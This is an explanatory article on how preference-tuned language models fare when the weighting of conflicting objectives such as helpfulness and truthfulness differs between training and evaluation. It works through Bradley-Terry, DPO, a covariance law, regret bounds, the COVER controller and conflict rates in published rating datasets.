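# Robustness of preference-tuned language models to changes in the mixture of conflicting objectives

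## What does it mean to tune a model on one mixture of preferences and judge it by another?

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that it more often gives the kind of answer people prefer. The tuning relies on comparisons in which a person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. That judgment usually combines several qualities, such as how helpful, truthful, brief or safe the answer is. Each quality that can be scored separately is an objective (or reward dimension). Whoever sets up the comparisons gives these objectives some relative importance, on purpose or not, and the tuned model reflects that weighting. The people who later use or test the model may weigh the objectives differently.

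Suppose someone types: "I have a bad cold and an interview on Friday. Which antibiotic should I ask my doctor for?" An obliging answer names a common antibiotic and suggests how to ask for it. A corrective answer explains that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Say, with invented numbers, that the obliging answer earns 0.9 out of 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for truthfulness, and the corrective answer 0.5 and 0.9. To compare them, add up the scores r₁ to r_K on the K objectives, each multiplied by a weight:

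r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the mixture weights w are non-negative numbers that sum to one. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on truthfulness, the obliging answer scores 0.78 and the other answer scores 0.58. With the weights reversed, the obliging answer scores 0.42 and the other scores 0.82. The preferred answer changes at a helpfulness weight of 0.6, even though each answer's separate ratings for helpfulness and truthfulness stay the same.

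The training mixture is the set of weights behind the labels used in tuning, and the evaluation mixture is the set used to judge the tuned model. Any difference between them is a mixture shift. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, illustrate the same flip with two populations, in which a model tuned on the majority's preferences favours one completion but is then used by people who prefer the other. They also try a geometric mixture in place of the usual weighted sum, multiplying the scores after raising each to the power of its weight. This penalises answers with uneven scores more heavily. In the antibiotic case it moves the flip from 0.60 to about 0.65, because the obliging answer's 0.3 for truthfulness lowers the product.

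### From labels to a tuned model

Tuning starts from pairs. The developer samples two responses to a prompt, usually from the model as it stands before preference tuning (the reference model), and collects a label for the better one. The standard assumption about these labels is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

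P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in their rewards, and if the rewards are equal, each answer is equally likely to be preferred. A labeller who puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness gives the obliging answer a reward 0.20 higher than the other and prefers it 55% of the time, while one who puts 0.2 on helpfulness prefers it 40% of the time.

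In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the labels and then train the language model to earn high reward without straying far from the reference model. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the tuned model's distribution over responses and π_ref the reference model's. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the model near responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The problem has an exact solution:

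π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reference model gives the two antibiotic answers equally often and no others. By this formula, tuning on the 0.8/0.2 mixture makes the odds in favour of the obliging answer exp(0.20/β) to one. The tuned model gives that answer 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.1, and practically always with β = 0.02. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves a more general result. If the training weights and the evaluation weights each have a single best response, and the two responses differ, then under a weak enough penalty the tuned model does strictly worse than a system that first learns the evaluation weights and then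 picks the best response. The comparison somewhat favours the second system, because Gans assumes that it sees every candidate, knows the true scores and needs no resources to search.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, turns the exact solution around and solves it for the reward:

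r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is the margin:

m = β log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]

The margin m is how much more the tuned model favours y₁ over y₂ than the reference model does. DPO substitutes it for the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the average of −log σ(m) over the labelled pairs, with y₁ as the preferred response. The training mixture affects the model only through these labels. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, most strongly on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. With enough data, a flexible enough model and labels that follow Bradley-Terry, DPO reaches the same optimum as the older pipeline.

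### What a label leaves out

In the antibiotic example, DPO should end with a margin of 0.20, which is a gain of 0.32 from helpfulness minus a loss of 0.12 from truthfulness. The labels do not record these two parts. A labeller who cared only about helpfulness, and found the obliging answer slightly better, would produce the same label with the same probability. Nobody can estimate the weights from the labels alone, though a statistician could if they also had separate helpfulness and truthfulness scores for many pairs.

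UltraFeedback, a large and widely used dataset of model responses rated by GPT-4, began with separate ratings for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, plus an overall score. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers then reduce these ratings to pairwise labels, using either the overall score or the average of the other four. Anyone who tunes on the averaged version gives truthfulness a quarter of the weight in the training mixture, whether or not they meant to. The pairwise labels also omit the size of the difference, so a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

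Pooling labels made by different criteria causes a subtler problem. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model trained on both together is not given the criterion behind each comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context and proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. This ranking can differ from the one that average scores would give. Suppose 55% of labels come from judges who look only at helpfulness and 45% from judges who look only at truthfulness. The obliging answer wins 55% of its comparisons with the corrective one, so it ranks first. A weighted sum with 0.55 on helpfulness puts it second, at 0.63 against 0.68, because the sum depends on how badly it does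 on truthfulness and a count of wins does not. The share of the data that each criterion supplies is therefore not a mixture weight in the strict sense. A weighted sum fits when each labeller combines the scores before choosing.

Pairwise comparisons can misrepresent the values of even one careful labeller. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who holds several priorities and cannot always resolve conflicts between them. When forced to choose, this person may answer arbitrarily, and the learning algorithm then treats the answers as a narrow preference or noise. The paper's examples are mostly simpler decisions, such as whom a runaway trolley should spare, but Flanigan and Si argue that the problem arises wherever pairwise comparisons are used as evidence about values, including for language models.

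### ArmoRM, an instrument for setting the weights

To study mixture shift, researchers need labels whose weights they know, and the reward model ArmoRM supplies them. Wang and colleagues built it by adding a linear layer to an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and fitting that layer to ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, on 19 objectives from eight datasets. The objectives include helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, truthfulness, honesty, safety and five qualities of computer code. A second stage sets the weights according to the prompt, so safety can count for more when a question invites a dangerous answer.

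Experiments on mixture shift can skip that second stage. A researcher combines two of the 19 outputs in chosen proportions, uses the combined score to label pairs of responses, and tunes a model on those labels. Any of the 19 outputs can then be used to judge the tuned model. Xu and colleagues did this, training on equal mixtures of two objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity, and testing on objectives that weren't used for the labels. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) describes a very similar experiment.

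The way ArmoRM produces its scores affects what such experiments can show. The scores are one model's predictions of ratings that came from different judges, about 200 people in the United States for one dataset and GPT-4 for another. Because the judges differed, Wang and colleagues kept near-duplicate objectives separate, so there are two for helpfulness, and both correctness and the very similar truthfulness are included. They also found that most of the objectives correlate strongly with verbosity. An objective held out of training may therefore closely resemble one that was kept, which makes for an easy test. Measurements in *reward-lens* (2026) also put ArmoRM's typical score differences between two responses at only 0.02 to 0.10. Without rescaling, the Bradley-Terry formula turns a difference of 0.10 into a 52.5% chance that the better response wins. An experimenter has to either scale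 up the differences or always prefer the higher-scoring response, and that choice determines how clearly the labels reflect the mixture.

### Five changes that look alike

Discussions of robust tuning often put several kinds of change under the one name "preference shift". The antibiotic example separates them.

| What changes between tuning and use | Example |
|---|---|
| New weights on trained objectives | Labellers gave helpfulness 0.8; testers give it 0.2 |
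| Weight on an untrained objective | Testers also reward brevity, which labellers ignored |
| New mix of user groups | Most labellers were patients; most users are pharmacists |
| New prompts | Labellers saw questions about colds; users ask about tax |
| Noisy labels | Tired labellers click the wrong answer one time in ten |

Mixture shift includes both changing the weights on the objectives a model was tuned on and judging it with any weight on an objective it wasn't tuned on. The second case is harder, because tuning changes the score on an untrained objective only to the extent that this score correlates with the trained objectives across the reference model's responses.

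The line between these kinds of shift is not always clear. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sorts shifts into group, prompt and preference levels, and its preference level includes both noisy feedback and real differences of opinion. But random mistakes pull every label probability toward one half, while new weights on the objectives can change which response is preferred only when the objectives disagree about the pair. New prompts don't change the labelling rule.

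If patients and pharmacists agree on what is true and what is useful, and differ only in how much truth and usefulness should count, a new mix of the two groups can amount to a change of weights. Groups can also want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot tuned on feedback from mostly high-income customers, who have no use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Tuning then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which does serious harm to the few who need it.

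### Regret and worst-case value

A raw score is a poor measure of how much a shift in mixture harms performance, because high scores are easier to reach under some mixtures than others. A fairer measure compares the model with the matched model, the one that tuning on the evaluation mixture would have produced. Regret is the matched model's score minus the actual model's score, both under the evaluation mixture. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that regret is preferable because an optimal policy has zero regret whatever the weights, which makes results for different weights comparable.

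With β = 0.1 again, and a weight on helpfulness of 0.8 in training and 0.2 in evaluation, the tuned model gives the obliging answer 88% of the time and averages 0.468 under the evaluation mixture. The matched model gives it 2% of the time and averages 0.813, so the regret is 0.345. *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also penalizes both models for their distance from the reference model and calls the resulting difference the alignment gap, which is 0.318 here.

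Small shifts in the weights can do only limited damage, but the distance between weights is at best a rough guide to harm. If tuning reached its optimum and all scores lie between 0 and 1, the alignment gap cannot exceed the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The tuned model was already the best available under the old weights, so the matched model can outscore it only through the part of the score that the change in weights affects. This upper bound is loose (1.2 in the example). Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound, which grows with the square of the distance between the weights. Their proof assumes that any change in weights alters the combined reward by at least a proportional amount. That assumption fails when two objectives score every response alike, because moving weight from one to the other then leaves the combined reward unchanged and does no harm.

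When the evaluation mixture is unknown, regret on a single mixture is not enough. One alternative is the worst-case value, the lowest score a model gets over all the mixtures or groups under consideration. If every weighted sum is possible, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the model's weakest objective, so the worst-case value is the model's score on that objective. The max-min rule in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) is meant to raise this score. Another alternative is worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the matched model over those mixtures. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) calls this maximum utility loss.

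Worst-case value and regret can disagree. On a question to which nobody knows the answer, perhaps no informative response can score above 0.5 for truthfulness. A worst-case value of 0.5 then looks bad even though it cannot be improved, while regret at the worst-case mixture is zero. However, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a bound on regret for one set of available outcomes does not generally carry over to another. A regret figure measured with one reference model therefore may not hold for another.

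### Hedge or adapt

Someone who must release a single model without knowing the future weights can hedge. If we ignore the penalty, a model that gives the obliging answer 40% of the time averages 0.66 on both helpfulness and truthfulness, so it scores 0.66 under every mixture. No other blend of the two answers has a higher worst-case score. But this model also gives bad medical advice 40% of the time, so few people would call it robust. A third answer, which corrects the mistake and then lists what does ease a cold, might score 0.8 on both objectives and make the blend unnecessary. Hedging lowers scores only a little when such answers exist and the model can find them. Robust versions of DPO hedge in this way by training one model against the worst data distribution within some distance of the training data.

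If the user can state the weights, the system can adapt to them. It would give the corrective answer to a person who cares only about truth, scoring 0.9 compared with 0.66 for the blend. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends a single policy when the weights are known and stable, and a set of policies to choose from when they are unknown or likely to change. Following that advice requires somebody to make the choice before the system acts, and a hedge is for cases where nobody will.

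Adapting also has drawbacks. Gans notes that generating many candidates and selecting among them takes time and computing power, and that tuning on one fixed mixture can work better when a deployment lacks the resources for that search. The user also has to supply the weights, and Liu and colleagues doubt that people can reliably say how much honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should each count when they ask for advice on a sensitive political topic.

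## Why does tuning on one mixture raise some objectives and lower others?

At its theoretical optimum, preference tuning only changes how often the model gives responses it could already give. Responses with a high combined reward become more common and the rest become rarer. Average truthfulness rises if the responses that become more common tend to be more truthful than those they replace, and falls if they tend to be less truthful. This can happen even if the labellers gave truthfulness no weight. An exact version of this rule follows from the closed-form optimum.

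### The covariance law

Let λ = 1/β be the strength of tuning, so that λ = 0 is the reference model. For a single prompt, the closed-form optimum is then

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(λ r_w(y)) / Z_λ

Now take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to λ. The reference probability drops out because it doesn't depend on λ, the exponent contributes r_w(y), and the derivative of log Z_λ is the average combined reward under the current model, E_λ[r_w]. This gives

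dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) · (r_w(y) − E_λ[r_w])

A response therefore gains probability exactly when its combined reward is above the current average. To see what happens to some objective f, multiply both sides by the response's score f(y) and add up over all responses:

dE_λ[f]/dλ = E_λ[f · r_w] − E_λ[f] · E_λ[r_w] = Cov_λ(f, r_w)

Under the covariance law, an objective's average score changes as tuning strengthens, at a rate equal to the objective's covariance with the combined reward. The covariance is positive when responses that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other.

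*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form of the optimum to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the underlying identities for any score. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, apply the law to tuning on several objectives. They treat training as a series of small steps, each of which raises the combined reward with a penalty for moving away from the current model. Taking n ideal steps of size η produces the same model as tuning once at λ = nη.

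Because the combined reward is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

Cov(f, r_w) = w₁ Cov(f, r₁) + … + w_K Cov(f, r_K)

For a trained objective, one of these parts is its own weight times its own variance. That part is never negative, so it pushes the objective up, though the other parts can outweigh it. An untrained objective has no such part, so its initial direction depends entirely on its covariances with the trained objectives. It starts to rise if the weighted sum of these covariances is positive and to fall if the sum is negative. If the sum is zero, the objective starts out level but may change as tuning gets stronger. It stays level at every tuning strength if it is statistically independent of the combined reward across the reference model's responses.

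The covariance here is calculated across responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. Suppose easy questions get answers that are both helpful and truthful, and hard questions get answers that are neither. The two scores then correlate across the dataset, but that correlation has no effect on tuning, because tuning only changes the relative probabilities of answers to the same question.

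### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, scored for helpfulness and truthfulness: A (1.0, 0.2), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0.1, 1.0). The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, so its average helpfulness is 0.600 and its average truthfulness is 0.633. Let β be 0.25, so λ is 4.

With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on truthfulness, the combined rewards are 0.92, 0.70 and 0.19. Dividing by β gives 3.68, 2.80 and 0.76, and the exponentials of these are 39.65, 16.44 and 2.14, which sum to 58.23. The tuned model therefore gives A with probability 0.681, B with 0.282 and C with 0.037. Its average truthfulness is 0.681 × 0.2 + 0.282 × 0.7 + 0.037 × 1.0 = 0.371. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other weights, with the helpfulness weight first in each pair.

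| Tuned at | A | B | C | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Score at (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.630 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.882 | 0.371 | 0.422 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.642 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.319 | 0.872 | 0.817 |

Someone who weights the objectives at (0.1, 0.9) would be better off with the untuned model than with the one tuned at (0.9, 0.1). The matched model scores 0.817, so the regret is 0.395.

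The direction of the change can be predicted from the reference model's answers before any tuning. Across those answers, truthfulness has a variance of 0.109 and a covariance with helpfulness of −0.117. Its covariance with the combined reward is therefore 0.9 × (−0.117) + 0.1 × 0.109, or about −0.094, so truthfulness falls at first. At that rate it would lose 0.38 by λ = 4, but it loses only 0.26 because the covariance shrinks to −0.037 as the model chooses A more often and its answers vary less.

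With equal weights, truthfulness falls from 0.633 to 0.623 because the helpfulness scores are more spread out, which gives helpfulness slightly more influence on the combined reward than its weight alone would. In this example, both objectives rise at first only if the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.455 and 0.483. The model tuned at equal weights avoids very low scores when the mixture changes. It scores 0.625 under (0.1, 0.9) and 0.640 under (0.9, 0.1), though the matched models reach 0.817 and 0.831.

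In the equal-weights case, lowering β first reduces truthfulness, to a minimum of about 0.622 near β = 0.17. Truthfulness then rises because the model increasingly gives B and drops both A and C. At β = 0.05, truthfulness has reached 0.656 and helpfulness 0.709. A developer who stopped at β = 0.25 could wrongly conclude that the two objectives can't improve together.

Suppose that testers also score the three answers for brevity, which no labeller considered, and that the scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The untuned model averages 0.60. Tuning at (0.9, 0.1) raises brevity to 0.72, since A is both the most helpful answer and the shortest. Tuning at (0.5, 0.5) lowers it to 0.56, since B is long. Whether preference tuning helps or harms brevity therefore depends on which mixture produced the labels.

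### How much a shift can cost

The ceiling on the alignment gap, which is regret with the penalty counted, takes only a few lines to derive. Let w be the training weights and v the evaluation weights, with π_w and π_v the models that tuning on each would produce, and write J_v for the penalised score under v:

J_v(π) = E_π[r_v] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The regret is then J_v(π_v) − J_v(π_w). Because π_w is the best model under w, J_w(π_w) − J_w(π_v) cannot be negative, and adding it can only make the total larger:

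regret ≤ [J_v(π_v) − J_v(π_w)] + [J_w(π_w) − J_w(π_v)]

Each model's penalty now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the penalties cancel. What remains is the change in each weight times the gap between the two models on that objective:

regret ≤ Σ_k (v_k − w_k) · (E_v[r_k] − E_w[r_k]) ≤ R · Σ_k |v_k − w_k|

Here E_v and E_w are averages under π_v and π_w, and R is the largest range of any objective's scores. The last sum is the L1 distance between the weight vectors.

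For the three answers, a shift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) has an L1 distance of 1.6. With scores between 0 and 1, the bound says only that the regret is at most 1.6, which is more than the whole scale. The exact figure is easy to get. The proof of the closed-form optimum in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) rewrites the penalised score as a constant minus β times the divergence from the best model. It follows, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states in slightly different notation, that

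regret = β · KL(π_w ‖ π_v)

In the example this comes to 0.25 × 1.626 = 0.41, about a quarter of the bound. The bound is loose for two reasons. First, the derivation adds the regret from making the same shift in reverse, which is 0.44 and brings the total to 0.85. Second, the bound assumes that every objective changes by its entire range, which raises the total to 1.6. Between these two models, helpfulness differs by only 0.56 and truthfulness by 0.50.

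The bound is much looser when the objectives agree. Swapping the truthfulness scores of A and C gives A (1.0, 1.0), B (0.7, 0.7) and C (0.1, 0.2). The weights and the bound of 1.6 stay the same, but the regret drops from 0.41 to 0.0003. Tuning on either mixture now produces a model that gives A about 75% of the time. The model with the wrong weights even has a slightly higher average score, 0.915 against 0.909, because the matched model is only guaranteed to be best when the penalty is included.

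A result in *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) explains the difference. When tuning is gentle, the divergence between models tuned on two different rewards depends mainly on the variance of the gap between those rewards. In the notation used here,

regret ≈ Var(r_v − r_w) / (2β)

with the variance taken over the reference model's responses. With two objectives, the gap is the change in weight times the difference between the two scores. If helpful answers are also the truthful ones, that difference hardly varies from answer to answer, and changing the weights costs almost nothing. The formula also implies that halving a small shift cuts the regret to a quarter. It is only an approximation, and at β = 0.25 it gives 0.62 for the original three answers, well above the true 0.41.

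### Interference in real training runs

Everything so far assumes that tuning reaches its optimum. Lu and Jiang studied actual reinforcement learning on several objectives, in a paper first released in February 2026 and later revised. They describe a failure they call cross-objective interference, in which training improves some objectives while others get worse. They count it as interference when one objective falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improves.

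Lu and Jiang trained nine open models, four with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 to 8 billion, on tasks in mathematics, programming, instruction following, safety and summarization. Each run combined the task's main objective with one or two others. For mathematics, these were accuracy, clarity (a final answer in the required format, with visible steps) and conciseness. Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives. The simplest is a fixed weighted sum with equal weights. Others adjust the weights during training, keep some objectives above a minimum, favour whichever objective is furthest from its best value, or combine the objectives' separate gradients into one update.

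The core comparison covered three small models and ten methods, including Lu and Jiang's own. Interference appeared in 19 of these 30 runs on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. The two Qwen2.5 models accounted for 18 of the 19 cases, and the other came from the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy also fell on two larger models, from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama3.1-8B, but it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

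The declines under equal weights differ a good deal in kind, as these runs on 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models show:

| Task and objective | Start | Peak | End | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accuracy | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 989 to 113 |
| Programming, tests passed | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 73 to 19 |
| Summarization, coverage | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 44 to about 4 |

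The model lost part of a large gain in mathematics and ended up worse than it began in the other two tasks. Some of the mathematics loss could reflect unstable training, so Lu and Jiang also trained the same model on accuracy alone. It finished at 0.54, having lost 0.06 from its peak, compared with a loss of 0.14 when it trained on all three objectives. Most of the loss therefore came from competition between the objectives.

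The single-objective runs also show most clearly what happens to objectives with no weight. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89, probably because both rewards require a final answer in a particular format, which the base model rarely produced. Training on clarity alone raised accuracy from 0.02 to nearly 0.5, but accuracy then fell to 0.13. This is roughly what we would expect if the covariance changed sign after the model had learned the format. Training on conciseness alone produced two-token responses with no accuracy or clarity.

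That last run points to a limitation of the whole study. A response earns the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average of all responses so far in the run, so as responses shrink, the next one has to be shorter still. All three declines in the table came with sharply shorter responses, so this falling threshold may cause a good part of the interference. The other rewards are crude as well. "Helpfulness" in the instruction-following task is only a word count capped at 150. The penalty for diverging from the reference model was also very light, with a coefficient of 0.001. A developer with a learned reward model and a larger penalty might see less damage.

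### What the law misses

Much current training uses clipped reinforcement learning, so Lu and Jiang extended the law to cover it. Their main example is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several responses to a prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its combined score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It makes the tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely. Once a token's probability moves far enough in the intended direction (20% in these experiments), clipping removes it from the update.

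The extended law replaces the combined reward with the advantage after clipping. An objective that would have improved without clipping still improves if the part of the update that clipping removes is small relative to how strongly the update favours that objective. The proof applies to natural-gradient updates, an idealised kind of step that large-scale training rarely computes, but the experiments support the practical conclusion. With GRPO, interference appeared in 21 of 30 runs, and again all but one were on the Qwen2.5 models.

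The law did less well at predicting which objectives would fall. In the instruction-following task, it was consistent with the result: helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, far more than any other objective, and ended 0.04 below its starting point. But in the programming and summarization runs, the average covariance of the declining objective was positive, and almost no prompts had a negative one. Lu and Jiang attribute this to the law describing only a single step. That can't be the full explanation, because many small steps with positive covariance should add up to a rise. The rest of the gap probably arises because the derivation ignores that a neural network can't adjust the probability of one response without affecting others, and that real steps are not infinitely small.

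The law also doesn't explain why the same recipe harms Qwen2.5 but not Qwen3. Lu and Jiang offer a separate explanation based on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which holds when the gradient stays large while the model is far from its best score. They show that the condition is easier to meet if the model already gives the best response a fair probability and if the updates for that response's tokens reinforce each other. When the condition fails, training can stall at a solution that does well only on the easy objectives. This explanation is untested because checking it on a real model would take too much computation. A more familiar warning sign, gradients of different objectives pointing in opposite directions, rarely appeared, even on models where accuracy fell.

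*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for the closely related problem of measuring which training pressures make a given trait, such as a misaligned one, more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

### COVER

If a falling covariance predicts a falling objective, a training program can monitor the covariance and intervene. Lu and Jiang built such a controller, called COVER in the revised paper and CTWA in the February version. After each batch, COVER estimates the covariance between each objective's score and the clipped advantages and updates a running average. If the average for an objective drops below a chosen target, COVER raises that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, though raising one reduces the share of the others.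 The controller adds negligible computation.

In single runs on MATH-500, COVER did well on all three small models:

| Model | Accuracy lost from peak, equal weights | Accuracy lost from peak, COVER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The result for the Qwen2.5 base model looks fragile. When Lu and Jiang averaged three shorter runs on that model, COVER lost 0.157 from its peak and equal weights lost 0.141, so COVER no longer helped. It helped again only when they set the accuracy target so high that the covariance never reached it. At the highest target they tried, the loss from peak fell from 0.149 to 0.101 and final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435. Accuracy's share of the total weight also rose from 33% to 74%, and responses grew from 116 to 189 tokens. With a target that is never reached,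 the controller raises the accuracy weight at every step, which is mostly a gradual way of choosing a different training mixture.

It is hard to tell whether the timing of the weight changes adds anything. When Lu and Jiang fixed the weights at COVER's averages in the instruction-following task, instruction following scored 0.676, against 0.714 with COVER, but helpfulness scored 0.764, against 0.729. A model can also be sensitive to the mixture itself. In the same experiments, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.45 raised its score from 0.72 to 0.95 and lowered instruction following from 0.69 to 0.63.

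Elsewhere the results were mixed. In programming, COVER reduced the loss in tests passed from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. Lu and Jiang acknowledge this trade-off. On grade-school mathematics, where the objectives already improved together, COVER did no real harm (0.830 accuracy against 0.848). On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a modest target raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but higher targets sometimes led to the same collapse as equal weights, and results varied widely between runs.

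COVER did not help with summarization. Coverage ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under equal weights, even though its share of the total weight rose to 68%. Under the covariance law, an objective's own contribution to its improvement is its weight times its variance. Coverage hardly varies once nearly every sampled summary is four tokens long, which may explain why increasing its weight had so little effect.

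## How far do real objectives conflict, and what has tuning on one cost the others?

According to the covariance law, how much is lost when the objectives are reweighted depends on how their scores vary together across a model's responses. Published ratings give preliminary evidence that most qualities are at least somewhat positively correlated, a few nearly duplicate each other, and clear conflicts mostly involve length and safety.

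### Which objectives agree

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 datasets, paid annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report how each quality correlates with helpfulness in both datasets. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, do the same for UltraFeedback. They also count conflicts, meaning pairs of responses to the same prompt in which one response scores higher on helpfulness and the other scores higher on a second objective.

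| Objective compared with helpfulness | Correlation in the first dataset | Correlation in HelpSteer2 | Pairs in conflict, first dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.853 | 0.943 | 3% |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.635 | 0.498 | 7% |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.236 | 0.181 | 20% |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | 0.256 | 0.060 | 23% |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.698 | – | 16% |
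| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.635 | – | 18% |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.615 | – | 19% |

Correctness measures nearly the same thing as helpfulness. None of these objectives opposes helpfulness outright, but brevity does. Preferring short answers reverses the verbosity score, which raises the share of pairs in conflict from 23% to 77%.

The conflict rates leave out ties, which are common. Only about half of the UltraFeedback pairs have a clear winner on both helpfulness and truthfulness, so the two objectives favour different responses in about 9% of all pairs.

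Truthfulness and coherence have similar correlations with helpfulness, but truthfulness conflicts with helpfulness almost three times as often as coherence does. The conflict rate is more useful than the correlation because tuning responds only to differences between answers to the same prompt, while the correlations pool all prompts.

Both figures also depend on which models wrote the responses. Newer models wrote most of HelpSteer2, and their responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. Because the coherence scores vary so little, they predict helpfulness less well than they did in the first dataset. A correlation measured on one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

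Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict far more, at least on dangerous questions. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found conflicts in 54% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, which is slightly more than if the two labels were unrelated. The amount of conflict also depends on the task. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compares how two reward models rank responses from a model not yet tuned for either objective. The reward models systematically disagree on dialogue, but on summaries of online posts their agreement is close to chance. When agreement is at chance, the covariance law predicts that tuning on one objective will leave the other roughly unchanged.

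Researchers disagree about whether conflicting pairs harm training. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared training sets of equal size with 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% conflicting pairs. More conflict lowered the whole Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. With 90% conflict, one of the two methods tested did little better than no tuning. Fewer conflicts also narrowed the range of trade-offs the models covered. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, found that removing all conflicting pairs can worsen the result, because some carry information that no other pair supplies. These findings are compatible if a modest number of well-chosen conflicts helps and a large number of arbitrary ones hurts.

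### How much of the agreement comes from length

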